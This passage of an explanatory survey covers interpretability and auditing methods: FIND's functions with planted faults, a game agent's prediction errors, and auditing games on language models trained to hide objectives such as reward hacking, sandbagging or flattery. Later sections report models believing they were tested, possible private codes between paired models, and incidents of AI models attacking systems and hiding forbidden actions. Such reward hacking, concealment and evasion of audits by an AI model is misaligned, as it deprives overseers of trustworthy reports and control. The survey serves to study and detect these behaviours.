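Lapuschkin and colleagues had nevertheless used maps to find the horse tag without being warned about it. The maps could show the tag because some of the pictures they examined contained it. Adebayo and colleagues also considered a user who sees only images without the cue, and found that attribution maps did not reliably reveal the hidden tag or stripes. They recommend using maps to check a suspected visible cue on images that contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may help even when the cue is unknown, and proposes a way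 to compare them.

### Functions with an answer key

AI systems now write many of the descriptions of units in other networks, and these descriptions need testing too. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions that resemble parts of trained networks. Some calculate with numbers or edit text. Others imitate a neuron for a concept such as road transport, or recall facts such as a country's capital. Some have a planted fault, such as returning "undefined" for every country in Asia. An AI agent had to describe what a function did by running it on any inputs it chose, without seeing the code.

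For numerical functions, the agent also had to write code that reproduced the function. If f is the true function and g is the agent's version, the code passed when

average of (f(x) − g(x))² ÷ average of f(x)² < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128. This measures overall similarity and can miss a local fault. Suppose f returns the size of x without its sign, except between 0 and 10, where it always returns 64. An agent that misses the exception has an error of only about 0.02 and passes.

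GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code passed for 33% of the numerical functions and 23% of the text functions. One function dropped from 9.7 to 0.7 as x rose, mostly between 5 and 7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got the right values, but then wrote that the drop occurred between −6 and 0.

In other cases GPT-4 never tried the right inputs. It tended to start with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds only to arachnids. A separate model checked each description of a concept function by using the description to choose which of three words the function would respond to. GPT-4's success rate was 56% when it chose all its own inputs. When the researchers gave it ten words to start with, two of them related to the concept, the rate rose to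 89%. Today's agents are much more capable, but they too can miss a fault that appears only on inputs they never test.

### Errors in a game agent's predictions

Researchers at Oregon State University had people look for faults that nobody had planted. They built Tug of War, a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which two AI agents send out troops to destroy each other's bases. One of their agents planned ahead by predicting the results of each possible action. An interface showed people these predictions beside what actually happened. The rules of the game make some errors easy to recognise. For instance, a base can never regain health, so any prediction that it will is wrong.

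Good results can hide such errors. *Beyond Value* (2022) describes an agent that won 80% to 90% of its games against other types of agent. In a game it lost, the developers found that it had predicted having a unit called an "immortal", although it had built nothing that could produce one. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) reports that prediction errors did not necessarily show in the action the agent chose.

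People who explored the interface in their own way varied widely in how many faults they found. The researchers therefore adapted the after-action review, which the military uses to analyse missions. For each decision, participants wrote down what happened, why they thought it happened and what should change. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, found that this helped people organise their thoughts and show that some of the agent's predictions were false. In a later study by Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, participants who followed the review found a larger share of the faults than those who did not, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real. Both groups had the same interface, so the improvement came from how people used it.

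### Auditing language models

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other teams try to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a language model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores without doing what the task was meant to achieve. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

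Marks and colleagues also introduced a way around the concealment. A chat model normally writes the assistant's replies, but an auditor can make it write the user's next message instead. The model may then reveal information it has learned to withhold when writing as the assistant. In another game that year, auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

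People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, and gave it 56 models to audit. They took 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one version had stronger training against confessing than the other.

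The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
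| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Reading conversations collected by another auditing program | 30.9 |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3 |

The first three tools did not improve on ordinary chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself. The agent did not use plain-text continuation at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Honesty steering did harm because models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

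Tools that read activations sometimes helped. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown features related to regulation and criticism of governments, so the agent asked about AI policy. But when a helper wrote the openings of the model's replies, the agent succeeded in 15 runs without access to activations.

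In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent did not follow up this useful clue and instead asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Similarly, GPT-4 measured a function correctly and then described it wrongly.

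The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing, but 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool tested only on the easier models could therefore seem much more useful than it is. Models whose bad behaviour develops during normal training may be harder still, because deliberate training on one behaviour tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model.

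*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool, which consists of two copies of a model trained together. The first is trained to describe an activation in words, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. On a benchmark with one deliberately misaligned model, agents that used these descriptions did better than the comparison agents and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data.

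Anthropic also used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions sometimes indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. Training rewards the two copies only for rebuilding the activation, not for describing it accurately, so they could develop a private code, as a cooperating selector and classifier can. The researchers checked their findings on Claude with independent methods.

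### From full explanations to current problems

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

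Lindsey's first reason is that safety researchers already need these tools to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect later models.

The second is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to develop monitors that read activations.

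Lindsey also points to real incidents in which Claude and other AI models attacked computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what led to its decision, and they may not be able to learn this from its written answers.

In AuditBench, the best tools worked only with text. But the hidden behaviours in those models affected what they wrote, and many of the models had learned them from written descriptions. If a model's text reveals less of its reasoning, text-based tools will have less evidence to use. Tools that read activations would then matter more, but that does not show they are ready. On the AuditBench models with stronger training against confessing, activation-reading tools did worse on average than ordinary chat.
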